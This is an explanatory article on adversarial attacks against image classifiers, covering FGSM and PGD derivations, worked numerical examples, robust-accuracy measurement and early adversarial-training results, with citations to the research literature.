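# FGSM, PGD and gradient masking: why a defence that only flattens outputs can look robust

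## Classifiers, evasion attacks and what robust accuracy measures

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In image recognition, the change is often too small for a person to notice. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and projected gradient descent (PGD) are two standard methods for computing such inputs. Both follow the gradient of the model's loss, which is how fast the loss rises or falls as each pixel changes. Researchers mostly use them to test a model's robustness, which they measure by counting how many inputs the model still classifies correctly under attack.

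A defence can make FGSM and PGD fail, and so look robust, by making the gradient useless without removing any of the model's errors. Researchers call this gradient masking. It is part of a wider pattern of failed evaluations. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) observed that other researchers quickly refute most papers that propose a defence.

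### From pixels to a predicted class

A digital image is a grid of numbers. An 8-bit image stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, with three values per pixel (red, green and blue) if it is in colour. Software usually divides these values by 255 so that they lie between 0 and 1. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers. A neural network passes this list through layers of weighted sums and simple non-linear functions to produce one raw score for each class. These scores are called logits and written z.

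Suppose a network with three classes is given a photograph of a cat and outputs logits of 2.0 for cat, 1.0 for dog and −1.0 for fox. Logits can be negative and need not sum to a fixed value. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. The three powers are 7.39, 2.72 and 0.37, which sum to 10.48, so the probabilities are about 0.705 for cat, 0.259 for dog and 0.035 for fox. The classifier predicts the class with the largest probability, which is always the class with the largest logit, so here it correctly predicts cat.

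The cross-entropy loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to the true class. For the cat photograph, it is −ln 0.705, or about 0.35. If the same output had come from a photograph of a fox, the loss would have been −ln 0.035, or about 3.35. Training reduces this loss, while FGSM and PGD are usually used to increase it.

The loss is not quite the thing an attacker cares about, though. What decides between a right and a wrong answer is the margin: the true class's logit minus the largest other logit. In the example it is 2.0 − 1.0 = 1.0, and the classifier errs once it drops below zero. Loss and margin can come apart, and the easiest way to see it is to add a temperature, a number T that divides all the logits before the softmax:

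| Temperature T | Logits after division | P(cat) | P(dog) | P(fox) | Cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20, 10, −10 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | almost 0 | 0.00005 |
| 1 | 2, 1, −1 | 0.705 | 0.259 | 0.035 | 0.349 |
| 10 | 0.2, 0.1, −0.1 | 0.378 | 0.342 | 0.280 | 0.973 |

A high temperature evens out the probabilities and a low one sharpens them. Dividing the logits by T is the same as multiplying them by a logit scale s = 1/T. Across the rows, the loss goes from near zero to almost one, but the prediction is always "cat". Dividing by a positive number never changes which logit is largest, so the three versions make the same prediction on every image, including the ones they get wrong.

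### The gradient with respect to the input

Training also uses gradients, but with respect to the weights. The image stays fixed, the gradient has one entry for each weight, and the training algorithm changes the weights to lower the loss. An attacker instead keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels, using a gradient with one entry for each input value, 3,072 of them for the small colour picture. If the entry for a value is 0.8, raising that value by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.008. If the entry is negative, the attacker lowers the value to raise the loss. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) pointed out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, which introduced FGSM, that computing the input gradient takes little compute, because backpropagation, the procedure that yields the weight gradients in training, yields it as well.

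In a linear classifier, the score is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, so its gradient is the list of weights and is the same at every point. In a neural network, the gradient changes from one image to the next. It gives the slope at the image where it is computed, and the slope may differ even a short distance away. FGSM takes a single step based on that slope, while PGD takes many small steps and recomputes the slope before each one. Both are first-order attacks, which means they are guided only by the gradient of a loss.

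### What the attacker may do

FGSM and PGD are evasion attacks, in which the attacker changes only the inputs to a trained model. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, separates evasion from poisoning by the stage at which the attacker acts. Poisoning interferes with training, for instance by adding altered samples to the training data.

Spam and malware filters gave researchers an early reason to study evasion attacks. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first presented in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues used gradients to alter malicious PDF files until a detector passed them as harmless. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported that deep image classifiers misclassify images with tiny, deliberately computed changes. The same images often fooled other networks that the team had trained separately.

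An attacker with no limits could replace the picture of a cat with one of a dog, so an evaluation needs a rule about how much an image may change. For images, the usual rule is a perturbation budget ε under the max-norm. An altered image x′ is allowed if no input value differs from the original x by more than ε, which means the largest entry of |x′ − x| is at most ε. The set of allowed images is called the max-norm ball around x, although it is shaped like a box because each value can change by up to ε in either direction, independently of the others.

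A common budget is 8/255, or about 0.031 on the scale from 0 to 1. In an 8-bit image, this lets each value change by up to eight brightness levels. A value of 120 may become anything from 112 to 128, and a value of 3 anything from 0 to 11, since it cannot go below zero. A change this small should leave a cat looking like a cat, so any new answer is a mistake. This assumption becomes less reliable with larger budgets. Carlini and colleagues put the limit for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs, well below 0.2, where most images become unrecognisable, while people can often still read the handwritten digits of the MNIST benchmark at 0.3. At 0.5 the attacker can turn any image into uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guess.

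Real attackers don't have to keep their changes within a max-norm limit. They can crop, rotate or repaint an image, and in malware detection the altered file need not resemble the original as long as it still does its damage. Carlini and colleagues concede that the max-norm setting and similar ones are highly limited. But they argue that a model that fails even in this setting will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions, and that a precise rule makes it possible to refute a claim of robustness.

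Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has the complete model, including its weights, and can compute input gradients directly. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines a black-box attacker as one that sees only the model's outputs, which may be all the probabilities or just the predicted class. Evaluations normally assume white-box access, even where a real attacker would have less. This follows Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure when the enemy knows how it works. A model that withstands every white-box attacker also withstands every black-box one, but the reverse does not hold.

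An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong class, while a targeted attack must produce a particular class chosen by the attacker, such as "fox" for the cat. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of the field, calls these goals error-generic and error-specific. An untargeted attack usually lowers the score of the true class, while a targeted attack raises the score of another class. Targeting each wrong class in turn sometimes works when a single untargeted attempt fails, even though the untargeted goal should be easier.

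An attacker without access to a model's gradients can use a transfer attack, which means computing the perturbation on another model, often one trained for the purpose on similar data, and then applying it to the target. Biggio and colleagues already described this for an attacker who can collect suitable data and train a surrogate on the real system's answers. Transferred perturbations are less effective, but they can still cause many errors. In one experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues, a digit classifier got 89.4% of images wrong when they computed the FGSM perturbations on that kind of model directly, and 40.9% when they computed them on a second network, whose training had included adversarial examples. Because transfer attacks don't need the target's gradients, they are useful against defences that make those gradients uninformative.

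### What a failed attack shows

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a classifier gets right. The corresponding worst-case measure for robustness is the share it gets right both unmodified and under every allowed change. Ordinary sampling will not measure this, because it can miss rare failures, and an attacker who is searching for failures needs only one. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, where a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

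Checking every allowed image is also infeasible. With a budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in the small colour picture can take up to 17 levels, which gives up to roughly 10 to the power 3,780 images for one photograph. A shortcut is unlikely to exist in general. *RobustBlack* (2024) notes that the exact computation is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, and nobody knows an efficient general method for NP-hard problems.

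So evaluators run an attack and count the images the classifier still gets right. Suppose a classifier gets 940 of 1,000 test images right, a clean accuracy of 94%, and an attack then finds an adversarial example for 300 of the 940. The robust accuracy under that attack is 64%. The 300 failures are certain, because anyone can feed the altered images to the classifier and check. For each of the other 640, either no adversarial example exists within the budget or this attack missed it. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) states that a failed attack means that "no adversarial example has been found yet". The worst-case accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 64%. If a better attack next year finds adversarial examples for 200 more of the images, the measured robust accuracy will drop to 44% even though the classifier hasn't changed.

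Robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, and a stronger attack makes the bound tighter. The literature uses the term somewhat inconsistently. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, define it as worst-case accuracy itself, then explain that in practice one can only bound it from above. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) defines it as accuracy under a PGD attack with a fixed step size, which can be measured. The second definition is more useful, provided that the attack is named beside the number.

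Running several attacks helps only if one combines the results image by image. *New CleverHans Feature* (Goodfellow, 2018), a note on a software library of attacks, warns against the common practice of listing the error rate for each attack and taking the worst. If ten attacks each work on a different tenth of the images, robust accuracy is 90% under each attack, so the worst result on the list is also 90%. But at least one attack works on every image, so the worst-case accuracy is zero.

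A lower bound on worst-case accuracy requires proof. For some networks, researchers can prove that no adversarial example exists within the budget around a given image, and the share of test images that are correctly classified and have such a proof gives the bound. If proofs covered 300 of the 1,000 images in the example, the true figure would lie between 30% and 44%. However, most proof methods require a network designed to suit them, and each proof covers only one test image. Most proposed defences have no useful lower bound, only the upper bound measured by attacks.

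Robust accuracy measured with a standard attack can be far too high. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) reports a digit classifier for which the upper bound from PGD was more than 22 percentage points higher than the bound from a stronger attack. Possible causes include a bug, a badly chosen step size or too few steps. Doldo and colleagues found that PGD breaks most of the images it can break within a few steps but needs thousands for some. Another cause is gradient masking, in which the model's gradients do not lead to adversarial examples that exist within the budget. More steps may not help in that case, but an attack that searches in some other way could still find those examples.

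## The fast gradient sign method

FGSM changes every input value by the same amount, ε, and uses the gradient of the loss only to decide whether each value goes up or down. Goodfellow and colleagues derived this rule by replacing the loss with a linear approximation and finding the change that increases that approximation most when no input value can change by more than ε.

### Deriving the step

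Let J(x, y) be the loss on an image x with true class y, let g be the gradient of J with respect to x, and let η be the change the attacker makes. Both g and η have one entry for each input value. For small changes,

J(x + η, y) ≈ J(x, y) + g₁η₁ + g₂η₂ + … + gₙηₙ.

The attacker cannot influence J(x, y), so the task is to make the sum as large as possible while keeping every ηᵢ between −ε and ε. Each ηᵢ appears in only one term, and the max-norm limits each one separately, so the attacker can choose them one at a time. If gᵢ is positive, the best choice is ηᵢ = ε. If gᵢ is negative, it is ηᵢ = −ε. Either way the term contributes ε|gᵢ|. Together these choices give the FGSM formula:

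x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y)).

The sign function returns +1 for a positive entry, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. Under the linear approximation, the loss rises by ε times the L1 norm of the gradient, ‖g‖₁, which is the sum of the absolute values of its entries.

The gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest only when the limit applies to the straight-line length of the change, known as the L2 norm. FGSM uses a max-norm limit, which lets every pixel move by up to ε regardless of how far the others move. It therefore discards the sizes of the gradient entries and moves each pixel by the full ε, since a smaller move would leave some of the allowed change unused.

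If the gradient is (0.8, −0.1, 0.02) and the budget is 0.1, FGSM changes the inputs by (0.1, −0.1, 0.1), which raises the linearised loss by 0.092. A step along the gradient stops when the first input reaches its limit, at (0.1, −0.0125, 0.0025), and raises the linearised loss by only 0.081. The gap is much wider with more inputs. If one entry of the gradient is 1.0 and 783 others are 0.1, the sign step raises the linearised loss by 7.93 and the step along the gradient raises it by 0.88. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) give the general rule that each way of measuring the perturbation has its own best direction and matching norm of the gradient.

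The length of the gradient does not affect the FGSM perturbation. For any positive number c, sign(cg) = sign(g), so a gradient of (0.0008, −0.0001, 0.00002) gives the same altered image as the one above. The length affects only how much the loss should rise.

### Choosing a target and staying within the pixel range

The formula above is for an untargeted attack. For a targeted one, the attacker computes the loss as if the target were the correct answer and then lowers it:

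x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y_target)).

With cross-entropy, this raises the probability of the target class. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) notes that ImageNet has many similar classes, so an untargeted attack may only change the prediction from one breed of sled dog to another. A targeted attack can avoid this by aiming for the class to which the model assigns the lowest probability, which usually looks nothing like the original.

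Adding or subtracting ε can also push a value outside the valid range, so implementations clip the result. For an original value X on the 8-bit scale, *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) gives the permitted range as max(0, X − ε) to min(255, X + ε). The derivation still holds with clipping, because each value moves as far as allowed in the direction that raises the linearised loss. Clipping is optional in CleverHans, a software library of attacks described by Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2016) in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*.

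### How small changes add up

A linear model that scores 28 by 28 MNIST digits has 784 inputs, one for each pixel, and its score is the weighted sum wᵀx. If every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1, an attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.1 can move the score by only 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 through any one pixel. But if the attacker changes every pixel by 0.1 in the direction of its weight's sign, the 784 contributions add up and the score rises by 7.84.

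Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If a coin toss decides whether each pixel goes up or down, the average effect on the score is zero and its typical size is 0.01 × √784, or 0.28. The sign step changes the score 28 times as much, even though no pixel moves further. Suppose the model turns its score into a probability with the logistic function, and the score starts at 3.92, which gives 98%. The sign step can lower the score to −3.92 and the probability to 2%, while a typical unlucky set of coin tosses lowers the probability only to about 97.4%.

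With n inputs and weights of average size m, the sign step moves the score by εmn. An 8-bit image discards any difference smaller than one brightness level, so Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a sensible classifier should not change its answer because of differences that small. A linear model with enough inputs may change its answer anyway, because it adds up the effects of all the differences.

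The cancelling also explains why training on noisy images is a poor defence. In two control experiments, Goodfellow and colleagues trained digit classifiers on images with random noise of up to ε per pixel. They still misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of FGSM examples, about the same as a classifier trained without noise.

### Where FGSM is exact

For logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, FGSM finds the worst allowed change and not just an approximation to it. Let the label y be 1 or −1 and the score be wᵀx + b. The margin is then y(wᵀx + b), and the loss is ln(1 + e^(−margin)). The gradient of this loss is −y times a positive number times w, so its sign is −y · sign(w) at every point. The FGSM step changes the margin by

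−ε · wᵀsign(w) = −ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = −ε‖w‖₁.

For example, with weights of 0.5, −0.3 and 0.2, wᵀsign(w) is 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.0, so a budget of 0.1 lowers the margin by 0.1. No allowed change can lower it further, because each input has already moved as far as it can in the direction that reduces the margin. The loss is curved, but it always rises as the margin falls, so the change that minimises the margin also maximises the loss.

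For this kind of model, accuracy under FGSM therefore equals worst-case accuracy, while for most models it is only an upper bound. An image is safe exactly when its margin is larger than ε‖w‖₁. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean images and 99% on FGSM examples at ε = 0.25.

The guarantee does not extend to a linear classifier with three or more classes. With more than two classes, the gradient mixes the weights of all the competing classes according to their current probabilities, so the resulting direction may differ from the best direction against any one of them.

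### The first tests

Goodfellow and colleagues also tried the attack on several undefended models with more than two classes:

| Model | Data | ε | Error under FGSM | Average confidence in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
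| Shallow RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

A maxout network is built from units that each output the largest of several weighted sums. An RBF network responds strongly only to inputs close to stored reference points, which is why its confidence in its wrong predictions was almost zero. Averaging the outputs of several models helped little. An ensemble of twelve maxout networks still had an error rate of 91.1% when the attack used the gradient of the whole ensemble.

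The MNIST budget of 0.25 leaves the digits legible because nearly every pixel is either ink or blank paper. Preprocessing had left the CIFAR-10 images with a standard deviation of about 0.5, so their budget of 0.1 is not directly comparable to the 8/255 that later evaluations use on a scale from 0 to 1.

The same paper then used FGSM for adversarial training. The training loss was the average of the loss on a clean image and the loss on its FGSM version, which the team kept recomputing as the network changed. The maxout network's error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, although its average confidence on the examples it still misclassified was 81.4%. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues later showed that, to a first approximation, this training adds a penalty of ε/2 times the L1 norm of the input gradient.

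The 17.9% error rate was for the same one-step attack that the network had trained on. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) found that training on one-step examples gave no robustness to multi-step attacks on ImageNet. Researchers later traced part of the apparent success of such training to gradient masking.

### Is linearity the cause of adversarial examples?

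Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples arise because deep networks are too linear. Szegedy and colleagues, who reported such examples in a 2013 paper, had suggested instead that they might lie in tiny, scattered pockets that ordinary test images almost never hit, which would mean the networks were too irregular. Designers choose nearly linear components because these make training easier. The popular ReLU unit, for instance, passes positive values through unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. If the whole network is close to linear around an image, the argument about 784 small changes applies to it as well.

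The success of FGSM was part of the evidence for linearity, since a method that assumes linearity should fail on a very irregular function. When an image was moved gradually along the FGSM direction, the logits changed in nearly straight lines. The wrong answers covered a wide, unbroken range of step sizes, which suggests that adversarial examples do not lie in tiny pockets. Linearity might also explain why different models make the same mistakes. On FGSM examples that fooled both the maxout network and the softmax classifier, the two gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the maxout and RBF networks.

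*A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) gives mathematical support for part of this. It studies networks with random weights and inputs of length √d, where d is the number of input values. With high probability, the output and the length of the gradient both stay roughly constant in size as d grows, and the gradient hardly changes until the input has moved a distance comparable to √d. A single gradient step of roughly constant length is therefore enough to flip the sign of the output. For a small colour picture with 3,072 values, √d is about 55, so such a step would be short compared with the input. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proves a similar result for convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, if the depth is fixed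 and the activation functions are smooth, which excludes ReLU.

These proofs cover untrained networks and steps along the gradient, so they do not directly show that FGSM works on a trained classifier. Bubeck and colleagues point out that adversarial training can produce networks that withstand a single gradient step, and that theory does not yet explain this well.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, challenged the linear explanation most directly. They objected that the εmn argument accounts only for the change in the score, while the score itself also grows with the number of inputs, so the ratio between the two stays the same. To test this, they enlarged MNIST digits from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier at each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%, and the perturbations needed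 to fool them on 99% of the digits looked equally strong to the eye, although the larger images had more than fifty times as many pixels.

They also built a linear classifier that has no adversarial examples in the usual sense. In their artificial data, the left half of each image was random noise, and the right half was black for one class and white for the other. The classifier learned to ignore the noise. To change its answer, an attacker had to turn the right half from black towards white, or the reverse, at which point a person would change their answer too.

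Whether the εmn argument holds up against the first objection depends on how the weights relate to the image. If they line up with its content, as in a classifier trained on enlarged digits, the score can grow in proportion to n. If they are random, the terms of the score mostly cancel and it grows only with √n. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues further corrected the argument by accounting for the standard practice of giving units with more inputs smaller starting weights, typically proportional to 1/√n. The score then stays about the same size while the effect of the sign step grows with √n, more slowly than the original argument predicted. In their experiments, the dependence on n persisted after training and weakened with stronger regularisation (penalties that keep the model from responding too sharply).

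Tanay and Griffin proposed a different cause of adversarial examples. Real images occupy only a thin region of the space of all possible pixel values. A boundary between two classes can separate the images correctly and still be tilted so that it lies very close to them. A small step in a direction along which the training images hardly vary then crosses the boundary. Stronger regularisation reduced the tilt in their linear experiments.

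Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), in their survey *Adversarial Examples*, concluded that linearity cannot explain the whole phenomenon, but that Tanay and Griffin had too little experimental evidence to refute the linear explanation. A nearly linear network may well also have a tilted boundary, since many small changes could add up to the step that crosses it. The survey also covers explanations based on the curvature of boundaries and the geometry of the data. A newer proposal, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), is that adversarial examples result from superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions.

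FGSM works whichever side of this debate is right, as long as the loss is close enough to linear within the budget around the image.

### The price of using one gradient

FGSM needs one forward pass through the network to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient. The 2013 method of Szegedy and colleagues solved a separate optimisation problem for every image, which made it too slow for large-scale adversarial training. FGSM is still used where speed matters. *SORA* (2026), a paper on fast adversarial training, describes a 2020 variant by Wong and colleagues that adds random noise within the budget, then takes an FGSM step from the noisy image. For some purposes, even one backward pass is too slow. In *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026) predict the gradient from the network's internal values during the forward pass.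 This raised the number of examples generated per second by 532% and kept much of the strength of FGSM.

FGSM takes little compute because it applies the slope at one point to the whole max-norm ball. If the loss curves, the full step can lower the loss instead of raising it. Suppose that changing one pixel by η changes the loss by η − 20η². The slope at η = 0 is 1, so FGSM with a budget of 0.1 raises the pixel by the full 0.1, and the loss falls by 0.1. A step of 0.025 would have raised the loss by 0.0125.

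One way to measure the problem is to take the cosine of the angle between the gradient at the image and the gradient at a random point in the ball. *SORA* describes this measure, which Andriushchenko and Flammarion introduced in 2020. The cosine is 1 if the two gradients point in the same direction, as in logistic regression. The closer it is to zero, the less one can infer about the rest of the ball from the gradient at the image.

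The effect appears in the ImageNet results of Kurakin and colleagues. Their undefended model classified 78.4% of clean images correctly. A single step towards the least likely class reduced this to 27.2% with a budget of 8 on the 8-bit scale, but only to 29.5% with a budget of 16. Worst-case accuracy cannot rise with the budget, because the larger budget allows every change that the smaller one does. The single step must therefore have missed adversarial examples for at least 2.3% of the images at the larger budget. It missed many more at the smaller budget, where ten steps of size 1, each with a new gradient, reduced the accuracy of the same kind of model to 1.8%.

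## Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) recomputes the gradient before each of its small steps, so it can follow a curved loss where FGSM overshoots. If a step takes the image too far, PGD moves it back to the nearest allowed image, which is the projection in the method's name.

### The algorithm

For an image x with true class y, a budget ε, a step size α and a number of steps T, the untargeted attack under the max-norm runs as follows:

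1. Add a random number between −ε and ε to each input value and clip the result to the valid pixel range.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at the current image.
3. Raise each value by α if its gradient entry is positive and lower it by α if the entry is negative.
4. Project onto the ball: if a value now differs from its original by more than ε, reset it to the nearest value that doesn't.
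5. Clip every value to the valid pixel range.
6. Stop if the classifier gets the image wrong. Otherwise go back to line 2, until the run has taken T steps.
7. If the run has failed, start another from a new random point, up to a chosen number of restarts. If they all fail, keep the point with the highest loss.

In symbols, lines 2 to 5 are

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₜ, y))),

where Π stands for the projection and the clipping. Suppose the budget is 8 on the 8-bit scale and the step size is 2. If a value started at 120 and has reached 127, the next step takes it to 129 and the projection returns it to 128. The max-norm and the pixel range both limit each value separately, so correcting the values one at a time gives the nearest allowed image. Each step costs as much as a whole FGSM attack, so 100 steps with 20 restarts cost up to 2,000 times as much.

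The attack is called "descent" by convention, because optimisation theory usually states problems as minimisation. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) describes it as PGD on the negative loss, −J, which is the same as gradient ascent on J. A targeted attack does descend, because it lowers the loss computed for the target class.

Lines 3 and 4 are different under an L2 budget, which limits the straight-line length of the total change δ to ε. The attack adds α · g/‖g‖₂, a step of length α in the direction of the gradient. If δ is then longer than ε, the attack multiplies it by ε/‖δ‖₂ to shrink it to length ε. With ε = 0.25, a change of (0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5, becomes (0.15, 0.2). In both versions, the length of the gradient does not affect the length of the step unless the gradient is exactly zero.

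PGD grew out of the basic iterative method, which *Adversarial examples in the physical world* introduced in 2016 as a simple extension of FGSM. The earlier method used the same signed steps and clipping as PGD, but it started from the unmodified image and had no restarts. The step size was one brightness level, and the number of steps was the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which is 10 steps for a budget of 8 and 20 for a budget of 16. This was enough for a pixel to reach the edge of the ball with a few steps to spare. On ImageNet, the method beat FGSM at budgets below 48. FGSM with a large budget mostly destroyed the picture, while the iterative attack made finer changes. Some authors call the attack PGD even when it starts from the unmodified image.

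### A one-dimensional example

Suppose the attacker can change only one input value, by an amount δ between −0.5 and 0.5. The loss is 10δ − 20δ², and the classifier errs when the loss exceeds 1. (Unlike cross-entropy, this artificial loss is negative for negative δ, but the steps work the same way.) The slope is 10 − 40δ, so the loss rises until δ = 0.25, where it is 1.25, and then falls. The adversarial examples have δ between about 0.138 and 0.362.

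The slope at zero is 10, so FGSM jumps to 0.5, where the loss is 0, and fails. For PGD the result depends on the step size. All the runs in this table start at zero:

| Attack | Points reached | Loss at those points | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.5 | 0 | Fails |
| PGD, α = 0.1 | 0.1, 0.2 | 0.8, 1.2 | Succeeds at the second step |
| PGD, α = 0.01, ten steps | 0.01 to 0.1 | At most 0.8 | Stops too early |
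| PGD, α = 0.3 | 0.3, 0, 0.3, 0, … | 1.2, 0, 1.2, 0, … | Succeeds at the first step |
| PGD, α = 0.4 | 0.4, 0, 0.4, 0, … | 0.8, 0, 0.8, 0, … | Never succeeds |

The row for α = 0.3 shows why the algorithm keeps the worst point. An even number of steps ends at zero, so the attack would seem to have failed if the attacker looked only at the last point. Doldo and colleagues note that the standard PGD code in three popular attack libraries runs all its steps without checking for success along the way.

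With α = 0.4, more steps don't help because the run jumps back and forth over the adversarial examples forever. A random start can help: a run that starts at −0.1, for instance, lands on 0.3 at the first step and succeeds. About half of all random starting points lead to an adversarial example at this step size, so an attack with five random starts would succeed about 97% of the time.

### Choosing the step size and the number of steps

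An attack with small steps and few of them may never reach the edge of the ball. Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, ran into this with a small neural network that detects intrusions in network traffic. In their earlier work PGD had been weaker than FGSM, which reviewers found odd, so they tested ten-step PGD with five step sizes. They averaged the network's accuracy over budgets from 0 to 0.30:

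| Attack | Furthest it can move a value | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.30 | 71.3% |
| PGD, α = 0.005 | 0.05 | 77.6% |
| PGD, α = 0.01 | 0.10 | 76.1% |
| PGD, α = 0.02 | 0.20 | 72.4% |
| PGD, α = 0.05 | 0.30 | 67.9% |
| PGD, α = 0.1 | 0.30 | 67.4% |

Rajhans and Khawarev attribute the anomaly to repeated clipping and consider it specific to normalised tabular data. The steps may simply have been too small, which would affect images equally. Ten steps of 0.01 add up to 0.10, only a third of the largest budget, and PGD overtook FGSM as soon as its steps could cover the whole budget. Rajhans and Khawarev recommend a step size of ε divided by the number of steps, but this reaches the edge only if every step goes in the same direction. With a random start, the steps may have to cover even more distance, because a value that starts at one edge of its range is 2ε away from the other.

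Running too many steps does no harm beyond the extra computation, but the added steps may achieve nothing. Doldo and colleagues attacked twelve defended image classifiers with up to 1,000 steps of size ε/4 per image. Most of the failed runs entered a cycle, as in the last row of the one-dimensional example. When PGD uses a fixed step size, each step depends only on the current point, so a run that returns to an earlier point will repeat itself forever. On eight of the classifiers, at least half of the failed runs were repeating within 90 steps.

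The cycles occurred on the surface of the ball. In the simplest kind, the gradient points to a spot outside the ball, and the image alternates between two surface points on either side of the best one. Stopping each run at its first repeated point gave exactly the same robust accuracy with up to 96% fewer steps. However, two classifiers for CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small photographs with 100 classes, hardly cycled within 1,000 steps.

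Once a run cycles, further steps of that run are useless, but the image may still be vulnerable. The run with α = 0.4 cycles even though more than a fifth of the allowed changes fool the classifier. Some attacks therefore adjust the step size as they go. Auto-PGD, for example, starts with steps of 2ε and halves them when too few recent steps have raised the loss, as *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) explains.

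### Attack and training as one problem

Mądry and colleagues put the attack and the defence into a single formula. If θ stands for the network's weights, the aim is to find

min over θ of E[ max over allowed δ of J(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where E is the average over images and their labels. The inner maximisation looks for the worst allowed change to each image, which is what an attacker does. The outer minimisation looks for weights that keep the loss low even on those worst images, which is adversarial training. Problems of this form go back to the statistician Abraham Wald, who worked on them from 1939. FGSM training fits the formula too, with a linear approximation in place of the true inner maximum.

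The formula is appealing because a good solution comes with a guarantee. If the highest cross-entropy loss anywhere in the ball around an image is below ln 2 (about 0.693), the true class has more than half of the probability at every point in the ball, so no attack within the ball can change the answer. But PGD gives only the highest loss it reached, which may be below the true maximum. The guarantee therefore holds only if PGD comes close to that maximum.

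Mądry and colleagues computed PGD examples for each batch of training images and updated the weights to lower the loss on those examples. Danskin's theorem justifies this by showing that, under certain conditions, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the worst image is also a gradient of the inner maximum. The conditions don't quite hold for networks with ReLU units, and PGD finds the worst image only approximately, but the loss on adversarial examples still fell steadily during training.

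Kurakin and colleagues had tried training on iterative examples for ImageNet the year before and gained nothing from it. They suspected that it might need much larger models. The 2017 results on smaller benchmarks agree with this at least in part. A small network trained against PGD learned nothing useful and gave the same answer for every image, although it could learn to classify unmodified images well. Larger networks did better. These are the accuracies of the larger of two CIFAR-10 networks, with a budget of 8 on the 8-bit scale:

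| Training images | Unmodified | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

The network in the second row would look the most robust of the three if FGSM were the only test, and it is even more accurate on FGSM-attacked images than on unmodified ones. However, PGD makes it misclassify every image. The PGD-trained network keeps 45.8% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD, but this training lowers its accuracy on unmodified images by about eight points.

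On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3 on the scale from 0 to 1, the PGD-trained network classified 98.8% of unmodified digits correctly. Its accuracy was 95.6% under FGSM, 93.2% under one run of 40 PGD steps and 89.3% under the strongest attack, which used 100 steps and 20 restarts. The team reported headline results of 89% for MNIST and 46% for CIFAR-10, published both networks and invited others to attack them.

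### The "universal" first-order adversary

Mądry and colleagues also argued that PGD is a "universal" adversary among first-order attacks. They conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients of the loss with respect to the input will not find inputs with much higher loss than PGD does. If so, a network that withstands PGD should withstand every other first-order attack.

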